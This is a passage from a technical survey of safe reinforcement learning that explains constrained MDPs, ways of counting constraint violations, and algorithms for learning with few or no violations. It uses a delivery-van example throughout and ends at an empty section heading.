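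Cheng attributes part of the caution to a flaw in the test. When the baseline's mean is unknown, an algorithm may compare the lowest plausible reward of the new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline. Suppose the two actions are identical, with a shared mean $\mu$ somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The separate comparison gives $0.4 - 0.9\times 0.6 = -0.14$, so the test counts the action as a loss. But the true difference is $\mu - 0.9\mu = 0.1\mu$, which is at least 0.04. Bounding the difference directly avoids this error.

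In Cheng's simulations of a linear bandit with varied past data, the learner returned to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds under the separate comparison. Bounding the difference directly reduced this to 19.4%. Also re-estimating the cost of past decisions as data came in reduced it to 0.5%, with no violations, and the learner earned almost exactly as much as an unconstrained one. When the past data came only from the baseline, as is more usual, the three figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%.

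This test was easy, though, because no action was more than 9% worse than the baseline, the rewards were linear, and the learner knew how large the noise was. Cheng makes no claim about non-linear or drifting rewards, or about live use. Much of the caution that Efroni and colleagues object to may well be unnecessary when the alternatives are all fairly similar to the baseline, but a learner with no other source of information has good reason to be cautious when an untried action might be disastrous.

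## Limits on expected cost and the ways of counting violations

A conservative constraint counts only lost reward, so it cannot limit an injury that the reward leaves out. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a separate signal for such harm. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ beside its reward $r(s,a)$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designers set a threshold $\tau$ for the total. In episodes of $H$ steps, the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ is

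$$V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The problem is to maximise the expected total reward $V_r^\pi$ while keeping the expected total cost $V_c^\pi$ at or below a threshold $\tau$. A problem can have several costs, each with its own threshold. Efroni and colleagues treat the requirement to match a baseline's performance as a special case in which the cost is the lost reward.

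A strictly safe policy has an expected cost below the threshold, and the difference is its margin, $\xi$. Many proofs about learning in CMDPs assume that such a policy exists, even if the learner does not know it.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the limit on expected cost among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward, so researchers can reuse much of the existing theory.

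### Solving a known CMDP

In an ordinary MDP, a planner can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state, given the value of what follows. This method fails under a cost limit, because whether a policy can take a risky action in one state without exceeding the limit depends on how much cost it incurs in all the others.

The standard solution uses the policy's occupancy measure, $q_h(s,a)$, which is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. If the planner knows the transition probabilities $p$, it can therefore find the best policy with a linear program:

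$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } h\ge 2,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad q_h(s,a)\ge 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The equalities ensure that the chance of being in a state equals the total chance of arriving there. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides: in state $s$ at step $h$, the policy takes action $a$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$.

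These probabilities need not be 0 or 1. Suppose a delivery van chooses between two roads on each trip. The fast road gives a reward of 1 and leads to a crash in 2% of trips, while the slow road gives 0.6 and never leads to a crash. A crash has a cost of 1, and the expected cost per trip must be at most 0.01. If the van takes the fast road with probability $x$, its expected reward is $0.6+0.4x$ and its expected cost is $0.02x$. The limit therefore requires $x$ to be at most 0.5, so the best policy takes each road with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.8. Without randomizing, the van would have to take the slow road on every trip, for a reward of only 0.6.

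Without a cost limit, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, because mixing two policies cannot get more reward than the better of them. Here the mixture does better because the slow road uses none of the cost that the limit allows. The mixture crashes once in 100 trips, which is as often as the limit permits. When additional cost brings additional reward, maximising reward tends to push cost up to the limit.

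### Weak and strong violation

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities or costs will probably use some policies that exceed the threshold. Let $\pi_k$ be its policy in episode $k$. Over $m$ episodes, theorists add up the excess cost in two ways:

$$
\text{weak violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right),\qquad
\text{strong violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right]_+,
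$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With several constraints, they usually report the largest total.

Suppose the expected cost alternates between $\tau+0.4$ and $\tau-0.4$ over 1,000 episodes. The 500 unsafe episodes contribute $+200$ to the weak violation and the 500 safe ones contribute $-200$, so the weak violation is 0, while the strong violation is 200. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. Any upper bound on strong violation is also an upper bound on weak violation, but an upper bound on weak violation need not bound strong violation.

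Papers do not always make clear which measure they bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) takes the positive part only after summing over all episodes, so the alternating learner would still have a violation of 0. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) calls the sum without cancellation "hard" violation and needs a modified algorithm to bound it.

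This kind of alternation happens in practice. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a widely used family of algorithms tends to oscillate around the best policy. The average over all the policies converges, but the latest policy may not. The usual guarantee covers only a mixture, which picks one of the past policies at random. If engineers stop training and keep the latest policy, its expected cost may be well above the threshold.

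Müller and colleagues also argue that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in this one. That is true, but the same objection applies to the expected-cost limit itself. If the van alternates between the fast and the slow road, its expected cost alternates between 0.02 and 0, and its strong violation over 1,000 trips is 5. If it tosses a coin before each trip, its strong violation is 0. In both cases, about 500 trips use the fast road and the expected number of crashes is 10. The strong violation differs only because the coin toss counts as part of the policy.

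Strong violation is still more informative about individual episodes. If it is at most 30, then the expected cost can exceed the threshold by 0.1 or more in at most 300 episodes. A bound on weak violation implies no such limit. But the total expected cost is exactly $m\tau$ plus the weak violation, so weak violation is the right measure when only the total harm matters, as with a factory's yearly emissions.

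Cancellation can distort regret too, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one. A van that always takes the fast road earns 0.2 more per trip than the coin-tossing policy, so its regret after 1,000 trips is $-200$. Efroni et al. and Müller et al. therefore also define a strong regret, which counts only the episodes in which the learner earned less than the best safe policy.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires $V_c^{\pi_k}\le\tau$ for every policy the learner deploys, including the early ones. This episode-wise safety is stricter than a small strong violation because it is the same as a strong violation of exactly 0. It also implies a weak violation of at most 0. Proofs of episode-wise safety are rare. Of the algorithms Wachi and colleagues list for online learning under an expected-cost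 limit, only one has a safety guarantee during training. More recent work, such as *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), tries to keep strong violation small instead.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

A system can meet its limit in every episode and still cause a lot of harm over many episodes. The coin-tossing van meets its limit of 0.01 in every episode, so its weak and strong violations are both 0. But it has about a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 100 trips, and over 10,000 trips it crashes about 100 times. To reduce the expected number of crashes in 10,000 trips to one, the designers would have to set the limit at 0.0001. To choose a sensible limit, they therefore need some idea of how many episodes the system will run.

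If an episode can contain at most one crash, and a crash costs 1, the expected cost equals the probability of crashing. If an agent can enter unsafe states several times in an episode, and each visit costs 1, the expected cost is the expected number of visits, which is at least the probability of one or more visits. A limit on expected cost therefore also limits this probability.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to choose a cost. Suppose an episode visits $n$ states and the designers want the chance of entering any unsafe one to be at most $\delta$. They charge $1-\delta/n$ for each unsafe state and $-\delta/n$ for each safe one, and require an expected total of at most 0. The total is the number of unsafe visits minus $\delta$, so the requirement holds exactly when the expected number of visits is at most $\delta$, and the probability of any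 visit is then at most $\delta$ as well. (If the algorithm discounts later costs, the guarantee holds only up to a small error, unless the designers tighten the constraint.)

The requirement can also reject policies that meet the limit on probability. If a policy enters an unsafe state in 0.5% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time, the expected number of visits per episode is 0.05. The policy fails the requirement for $\delta=0.01$, although its probability of entering the unsafe state is half the limit.

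### Limits on tail risk

An expected-cost limit is least informative when a few episodes account for most of the cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a threshold of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the threshold.

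A limit on tail risk applies to these worst episodes directly. Conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, or $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. In this example $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100, so the policy fails a tail limit of 25. Such a limit still allows individual episodes above 25, as long as the worst tenth averages at most 25.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a threshold of 25. On one task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19 and a tail of 139. On another, an algorithm of their own had an average of 20 and a tail of 204. In eight of the nine combinations of standard algorithm and task, however, the average cost was already above 25, so those policies also failed the expected-cost limit and do not show a weakness in it.

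Tetteh and Fleming tried replacing the limit with four kinds of stronger constraint, including some that penalised the tail directly, but none solved the problem on these tasks. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods kept the tail within the threshold and still earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and rewarding occur often enough. They present this only as an association, and most of their results come from three or fewer training runs.

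A tail limit adds very little when a harm either happens or does not. If a crash has cost 1 and happens with probability $p\le\alpha$, then $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is $p/\alpha$. Requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}\le 0.01$ therefore allows one crash in 1,000 trips, as would an expected-cost limit of 0.001. A tail limit differs from an expected-cost limit only when some accidents are much worse than others.

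### Almost-sure limits

An almost-sure limit requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the threshold with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\le\tau\Big]=1.$$

With $\tau=0.01$, this excludes the fast road, since even a rare crash breaks the limit. The van must always take the slow road, and its reward drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints of this type usually reduce the reward. Such constraints can also be impossible to meet. On a real slow road, the chance of a crash is small but not zero, so no policy that sends the van out satisfies the limit.

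A common compromise is a chance constraint, which lets an episode exceed its budget with a small probability $\delta$. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that this approach can fail badly when the budget is a hard limit.

In the examples of this 2023 paper, policies that are optimal under an expected-cost limit or a chance constraint can exceed the budget by an arbitrarily large amount. A chance constraint counts only whether an episode goes over budget. Once it has, further cost in that episode does not affect the constraint, so a policy that maximises reward can incur any amount of it to gain more reward. Giving the agent a smaller budget does not remove this incentive.

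### Limits on every step

A step-wise constraint applies to each state or action separately. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ and call the state unsafe if this exceeds a limit $\ell$. The violation over $m$ episodes is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[c(s_h^k)-\ell\right]_+,$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state that the agent actually visits at step $h$ of episode $k$. Nothing can offset an unsafe step here, whether it is a safe step in the same episode or a better outcome that might have happened.

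If every step meets the limit, the total cost of an episode is at most $H\ell$, so a step-wise constraint implies both an almost-sure and an expected limit of $H\ell$ per episode. The converse is false because a low total can include one very costly step. This is Xiong and colleagues' main argument for step-wise limits. Their example is a robot that has to avoid walls and water at every step, where many low-cost steps do not make up for a collision.

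A fixed limit on each step can forbid harmless behaviour. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a brief period of high energy use but not an empty battery. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, a flight takes 20 steps, and each step normally uses 4 units. To protect the battery, a fixed limit could be at most 5 units per step. A gust that raises one step's use to 15 units would break that limit, although the whole flight would use only 91. Raising the limit to 15 would permit the gust, but it would also permit a flight that uses 300 units.

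Kitamura and colleagues use the example to support a limit on the expected total, but such a limit does not protect the battery either. If nine flights use 85 units each and a tenth needs 150, the average is 91.5, and the drone runs out of power on the tenth flight. Protecting the battery requires an almost-sure limit on the total.

Wachi and colleagues prove that an almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to a step-wise limit whose threshold changes over time. At each step, the cost must not exceed what remains of the budget, which for the drone is the charge left in the battery. The gust is then acceptable early in the flight, so the objection applies only to fixed step-wise limits. They state a similar result for expected cost, but its thresholds depend on the policy's average cost, so a designer cannot set them in advance.

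Meeting a step-wise limit also requires looking ahead. A drone with 3 units left and no landing place within reach has not yet broken any limit, but it will whatever it does next. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if it is unsafe, or if every action has some chance of leading to a potentially unsafe state at the next step. With a known model, a planner can find all these states by working backwards from the end of the episode. If the starting state is potentially unsafe, every policy has some chance of entering an unsafe state.

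## Learning with a small total of violations

Müller and colleagues point out that a learner in an unknown CMDP cannot explore without violations unless further assumptions are made, because it can identify an unsafe action only by trying it. The usual aim is therefore to keep the total violation small over $K$ episodes. Efroni and colleagues laid the groundwork in 2020 with two kinds of algorithm, one that solves a linear program in every episode and one that penalizes the cost through a Lagrange multiplier.

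### Optimistic linear programs

The linear program for a known CMDP takes costs and transition probabilities as inputs. The OptCMDP algorithm supplies optimistic estimates of these inputs before each episode.

1. It averages the rewards and costs it has seen for each action in each state, and counts where each action led.
2. It moves every reward and cost estimate to the favourable end of its confidence interval, so the costs go down.
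3. It puts an interval around each transition probability, and lets the linear program choose the probabilities within these intervals together with the policy.
4. It follows the resulting policy for one episode and updates its averages and counts.

OptCMDP uses low estimates of costs so that, as long as the intervals contain the true values, every safe policy satisfies the program's constraints. The program then has a solution, and the best safe policy is among the candidates. The only safety assumption OptCMDP needs is that some safe policy exists.

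Optimism also gives a bound on strong violation. Let $\tilde V_c^k$ be the optimistic estimate of the cost of policy $\pi_k$. The program keeps this estimate at or below the threshold $\tau$, and the true cost is at least as high as the estimate, so

$$\left[V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right]_+ \;\le\; V_c^{\pi_k}-\tilde V_c^{k}.$$

The excess in each episode is at most that episode's estimation error, which is never negative, so the bound does not rely on some episodes offsetting others. After $n$ observations an estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, and these errors add up to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, strong regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with $K$. Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of transitions with positive probability.

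Solving the linear program takes a lot of computation because it has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, it has a billion variables in every episode. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, uses the average transition probabilities and makes up for their errors with larger adjustments to the rewards and costs. This reduces the program to a million variables and leaves the $\sqrt K$ term unchanged, but the term that does not grow with $K$ becomes much larger.

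### What a violation of order √K permits

Over $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, $\sqrt K$ is 100. Like a regret bound, a violation bound of this size does not require the learner to spread the excess evenly. If the constant multiplying $\sqrt K$ were 1, the learner could exceed the threshold by 1 in each of the first 100 episodes.

The delivery van can use up the whole allowance in another way. Suppose it knows the rewards of both roads but not the fast road's crash rate, which is 2%, and its limit is still an expected 0.01 crashes per trip. An optimistic learner takes the fast road on every trip until the lower end of its confidence interval for the crash rate rises above 1%. With Hoeffding's inequality and $\delta=0.05$, this takes about 15,000 trips, so in 10,000 trips the van never leaves the fast road. It has about 200 crashes, while the limit allows 100, and its strong violation is exactly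 100. An empirical Bernstein interval, which is narrower for rare events, would let the van react after about 3,000 trips. The confidence intervals that Efroni and colleagues use for costs in their proof are wider than the simple Hoeffding ones and would require several hundred thousand trips.

The actual constant is also far from 1. Take a problem with five states, two actions, two possible next states for each action, and ten steps per episode. With 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$ is 100,000. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so the total cost over all episodes cannot exceed 100,000 anyway. For a problem of this size, the theorem gives a meaningful bound only in much longer runs.

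### Putting a price on the cost

Most practical algorithms avoid the linear program. They use a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which works as a price per unit of cost, and look for a policy with a high value of

$$V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\left(V_c^{\pi}-\tau\right).$$

For a fixed price this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, so the learner can plan backwards from the last step. After each episode it adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

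$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right)\right\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for costs, rises after a violation and falls after a safe episode. A dual algorithm computes the best policy for the new multiplier after each update. A primal-dual algorithm only shifts the policy slightly towards the actions that look better under that multiplier, which takes even less computation. In an unknown CMDP, both use optimistic estimates of the rewards and costs.

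With a multiplier of $\lambda$, a trip on the fast road is worth $1-0.02\lambda$ and a trip on the slow road is worth 0.6, so the two are equal at $\lambda=20$. This is the right multiplier for the van, because its best safe policy is to take each road half the time, and that mix is optimal only when both roads are worth the same. But a primal-dual learner does not settle there, even if it knows the crash rate exactly.

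Suppose the agent starts with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0 and takes each road with probability 0.5. After each trip, it multiplies the odds of taking the fast road by $e^{5(0.4-0.02\lambda)}$ and adds 1,000 times the excess cost to $\lambda$.

| Trip | Price | Probability of taking the fast road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 0.996 |
| 7 | 46.9 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 56.0 | 0.60 |
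| 9 | 58.0 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 38.8 | below 0.001 |
| 13 | 18.8 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.64 |

The price passes 20 before trip 5, but by then the odds in favor of the fast road have grown to about 250 to 1, and it takes several more trips at a high price to bring them down. The price keeps rising during those trips. When it falls below 20 again, before trip 13, the odds against the fast road are about 300,000 to 1, so the van stays on the slow road until the price has been at zero for several trips. The cycle repeats about every 19 trips.

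Each cycle adds about 0.058 to the strong violation, or about 30 over 10,000 trips. The weak violation over the same trips is about $-28$, because the long stretches on the slow road more than offset the excess. The expected number of crashes is about 72, fewer than the limit allows. An engineer who looked only at the total would miss that the policy is over the limit on seven of every 19 trips.

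The update rule also shows why the classical analysis covers only weak violation. The price after an update is at least $\lambda_k+\eta(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau)$, and adding this up over all episodes, from a starting price of zero, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right)\le\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded and the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the right side is of order $\sqrt K$. But the left side is a signed sum, because the multiplier rises after unsafe episodes and falls after safe ones. Its final value therefore does not show how far the policies swung along the way.

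Efroni and colleagues prove bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on weak regret and weak violation for both a dual and a primal-dual algorithm. They assume that a strictly safe policy exists. Dividing the reward that this policy gives up by its safety margin gives an upper bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the van example, the slow road gives up 0.2 in reward and has a margin of 0.01, so the bound is 20, which is also the exact value of the multiplier. Both algorithms use this ratio to set their step sizes, so in practice someone must know or guess it.

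They believed that the weaker guarantee came from the optimisation method and not from a loose proof. They left open whether a Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted penalty for constraint violations to the objective, could bound strong violation. The question mattered in practice because most deep reinforcement learning with safety constraints uses such a method.

### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for primal-dual algorithms in 2024. They add $w\left(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\right)$ to the objective, where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $w$ is a small weight. The learner chooses the policy to make the objective large and $\lambda$ to make it small, so the entropy term discourages policies that commit fully to one action and the $\lambda^2$ term discourages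 large multipliers. Each update of $\lambda$ first multiplies the old value by $1-\eta w$, which damps oscillations much like friction on a pendulum.

With both terms, the problem has a unique solution, and each update multiplies the distance of the policy and the Lagrange multiplier from it by about $1-\eta w$, apart from a small error. This solution is for a slightly different problem, so the weight must shrink for the learner to approach the best safe policy of the original one. Müller and colleagues prove that the latest policy then converges in both reward and cost, which is called last-iterate convergence.

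The proven guarantee requires many episodes. Even with a known model, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates, or ten billion for $\varepsilon=0.1$. In an unknown CMDP, with $w=K^{-1/7}$, the strong regret and the strong violation are both of order $K^{0.93}$, which is about 5,200 for 10,000 episodes if the constant is 1. The violation bound implies that the share of episodes exceeding the threshold by 0.1 or more goes to zero, but it guarantees a share below 100% only after more than $10^{14}$ episodes.

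The mechanism seems to work much better than the bound guarantees. Müller and colleagues tested it on random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps, designed so that reward and safety conflict. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating, and changing the learning rate affected the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. The regularised version settled down. However, the ordinary algorithm did better by the weak measure. The experiments used hand-tuned parameters because, with the theorem's values, the benefit takes very many episodes to appear.

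### A price with two values

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves strong regret and strong violation of order $\sqrt K$ without regularisation or a linear program. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, switches the Lagrange multiplier between two values instead of adjusting it gradually. The multiplier is 0 if the optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the threshold, and $(H+1)/\xi$ otherwise, where $\xi$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the threshold.

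For the van, this multiplier is 200, ten times the right value. The fast road has a reward of 1 and an excess cost of 0.01, so its score is $1-200\times0.01=-1$, below the best safe policy's 0.8. Stradi and colleagues prove that with this multiplier no unsafe policy can score higher than the best safe one. In the ordinary scheme, an unsafe policy can outscore the best safe policy for a while and offset episodes with low reward. With the larger multiplier, it can do so only by as much as the estimation error, and these errors add up to order $\sqrt K$. A bound on the signed sum therefore gives a bound on the sum of the positive parts.

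The same idea bounds the violations. The Lagrange multiplier is slightly larger than necessary, and the surplus adds a penalty of $1/\xi$ for each unit of excess cost. These penalties add up to at most the learner's regret, which limits the total excess. Because the multiplier jumps back and forth, learning the policy requires a method that works when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Stradi and colleagues use an existing one that updates the policy state by state.

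CPD-PO does not need a known safe policy, but it takes the margin $\xi$ as an input. If the van's designers overestimated the margin as 0.2 instead of 0.01, the penalty weight would be 10, the fast road would score 0.9, and the learner would have a reason to prefer it to the best safe policy. If they underestimate the margin, the penalty weight is higher than necessary and the regret bound grows in proportion. There is also no proof that the latest policy converges.

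### Safety margins that shrink

Another way to reduce violations is to make the learner aim below the threshold at first. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, do this in an algorithm called OptPess-PrimalDual, which replaces the constraint in episode $k$ by

$$V_c^{\pi}+\epsilon_k\le\tau .$$

The safety margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. It makes the Lagrange multiplier rise faster, which pushes the learner towards safer policies. The estimates of reward and cost stay optimistic, and only the margin is pessimistic. Early on, the margin may be so large that no policy can meet the tightened constraint. A linear program would then have no feasible solution, but a primal-dual learner can still compute the best policy for the current multiplier.

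Added up over $K$ episodes, the margins come to order $\sqrt K$, just like the estimation errors, and Liu and colleagues choose them large enough to offset those errors. The weak violation then stays below a constant, however long the learner runs, while the regret is still of order $\sqrt K$. They assume that a strictly safe policy exists and that the designers know its expected cost, though not the policy itself. (With the policy as well, their other algorithm, OptPess-LP, avoids violations altogether.)

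When only the total harm matters, a constant weak violation is about as good a result as one could ask for, since the average cost per episode exceeds the threshold by an amount that falls as $1/K$. But in the small problem with five states, two actions and ten steps, if the strictly safe policy has a margin of 1, the constant is at least 25 million even without its logarithmic factors, so the bound starts to restrict the learner only after millions of episodes.

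This method still relies on cancellation. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* adapts the idea to strong violation with an algorithm called FlexDOME, which combines a shrinking safety margin with the regularisation of Müller and colleagues. The excess cost in episode $t$ is at most

$$\left[\,\text{learning error}_t+\text{regularisation error}_t-\epsilon_t\,\right]_+ ,$$

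so there is no violation in any episode where the margin is at least as large as the two errors together. Those errors shrink at different speeds. The effect of the starting policy fades as $t^{-1/2}$ and the error from the gradual updates as $t^{-1/3}$, but the statistical error and the regularisation error fall only as $t^{-1/6}$. FlexDOME therefore lets its margin fall as $t^{-1/6}$ too, with a large enough factor in front. After an initial phase the margin covers the errors in each episode separately, and the strong violation nearly stops growing.

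The margin also excludes high-reward policies, and the strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$. With constants of 1 again, this is about 2,150 for 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for order $\sqrt K$. However, the latest policy converges, and with suitable parameters it is eventually strictly within the threshold. Like CPD-PO, FlexDOME needs no known safe policy, but it uses the margin $\xi$ to cap the Lagrange multiplier.

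The near-constant bound on total violation is no better than the trivial one for any run of realistic length. The proof divides learning into two phases and assumes the largest possible violation, $H$, in every episode of the first. The length of that phase in episodes grows at least as fast as $H^9$, which is a billion for $H=10$.

The experiments are more encouraging, but they used the theoretical safety margin multiplied by $10^{-5}$, because the full margin was too conservative. On random CMDPs with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME kept the violation close to zero, while the ordinary primal-dual algorithm and an earlier regularised one oscillated and accumulated violations. The tradeoff, with a fixed threshold, was slightly more regret than the earlier regularised algorithm. Without regularisation, FlexDOME also oscillated. The smaller margin was enough on these problems,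 but the theorem does not cover it.

### How many episodes a good final policy takes

If only the final policy will affect anyone, as when the learner trains in a simulator, the number of episodes matters more than the violations during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) determines this number almost exactly. If the final policy may exceed the threshold by $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. This matches the lower bound for MDPs without constraints, so the constraint makes learning no harder when a small violation is acceptable. If the final policy must meet the threshold exactly, the learner needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ episodes. This also matches a lower bound, which holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state without first reaching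 that state.

In the earlier small problem, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\xi=1$, these formulas give a million episodes without exact safety and 100 million with it. Requiring exact safety multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\xi^2$, so the increase is largest when even the safest policy is only just safe.

The algorithm is primal-dual, but it updates the Lagrange multiplier inside its model, between episodes. It then plays a random mixture of all the policies these updates produced, so the multiplier swings only during the computation, and the agent's behavior in the environment reflects the average. This requires on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ updates per episode in the easier case, or 100 million in the example. To meet the threshold exactly, the algorithm aims below it by $\xi\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is 0.005 here.

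The policy it returns is again a mixture, this time over all episodes. The guarantee for this mixture follows from bounds on ordinary regret and weak violation, so it does not show that each policy in the mixture is safe. If the learner trains in the real world, it may exceed the threshold in many of the million episodes.

### Learning under step-wise limits

All these bounds concern expected costs. Xiong and colleagues instead add up the excess cost at every step the agent actually takes, and their algorithm SUCBVI keeps this total small. SUCBVI does not require every state to have a safe action, whereas some earlier work on limits of this kind assumed that the learner knows one in every state. A car already skidding, for example, may have no safe action, so the learner has to avoid the states that lead to the skid.

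Like OptCMDP, SUCBVI is optimistic about safety. It treats a state as unsafe only once the lower end of the confidence interval for its cost is above the limit $\ell$. It then works backwards through the transitions it has seen to find the potentially unsafe states, and rules out any action that could lead to one. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic value.

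The total violation is at most of order $\sqrt{ST}$ for $S$ states and $T=KH$ steps. Until the learner recognises a state as unsafe, the state's cost can exceed the limit by at most about the width of the interval, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. The excess over all visits to that state is then of order $\sqrt n$, and the sum over states is largest when the agent visits them all equally often, which gives $\sqrt{ST}$. Transitions that the learner has not yet seen can also cause violations, but each only once, so they add an amount that does not grow with $T$. Xiong and colleagues prove this bound together with a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, and show that no algorithm can improve on how either grows with $S$ and $T$.

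For five states and 10,000 episodes of ten steps, $\sqrt{ST}$ is about 700, which permits 700 unsafe steps if each exceeds the limit by 1. The learner can do much better if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $g$. It then recognises each one after about $1/g^2$ visits, with a total excess of about $1/g$ that does not grow with the length of the run. For $g=0.5$, this is about four visits to each unsafe state, or somewhat more with the logarithmic factors. If each visit is a collision with a wall, that may be tolerable for a robot but not for a car with passengers.

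## Learning with no violation in any episode

When people could be hurt, designers usually want every policy the learner runs to meet the cost limit, including the first. A learner can achieve this episode-wise safety only if it starts with some information about how to behave safely.

### Why the learner needs a safe policy to start with

Suppose the delivery van must make its trip on one of two roads. One is safe, and the other leads to a crash in 2% of trips. The algorithm is given this information, but not which road is which, and the limit is now an expected 0.005 crashes per trip. If the van takes road A with probability $x$, its expected number of crashes is $0.02x$ if A is the dangerous road and $0.02(1-x)$ if B is. For any $x$, at least one of these numbers is 0.01 or more, so every first policy breaks the limit in one of the two cases. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic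 Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every round, even in a simple bandit.

Most papers therefore assume that the designers supply a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ together with its expected cost $c_0$. Its margin $\xi=\tau-c_0$ has to be positive, because with no margin the learner could not try any untested policy. If an untested policy could have an expected cost as high as $H$, the learner can choose it with probability up to $\xi/(H-c_0)$ and still be sure of meeting the limit. With the original limit of 0.01 and a slow road that never leads to a crash, the van can try the fast road on 1% of its trips, even if it has to assume that every trip there ends in a crash.

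Stradi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Such a policy exists for a van, which can stay parked, but not for an aircraft in flight or a patient who needs treatment. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a simulator or recorded demonstrations to find the first safe policies.

Designers need many trips to test the policy in the real world. To show with 95% confidence that a road's crash rate is below 0.01, they need 299 trips without a crash. To show that it is below 0.005, which leaves half the limit as a margin, they need 598. If the crash rate is 0.02, they will crash after about 50 trips on average.

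### OptPess-LP

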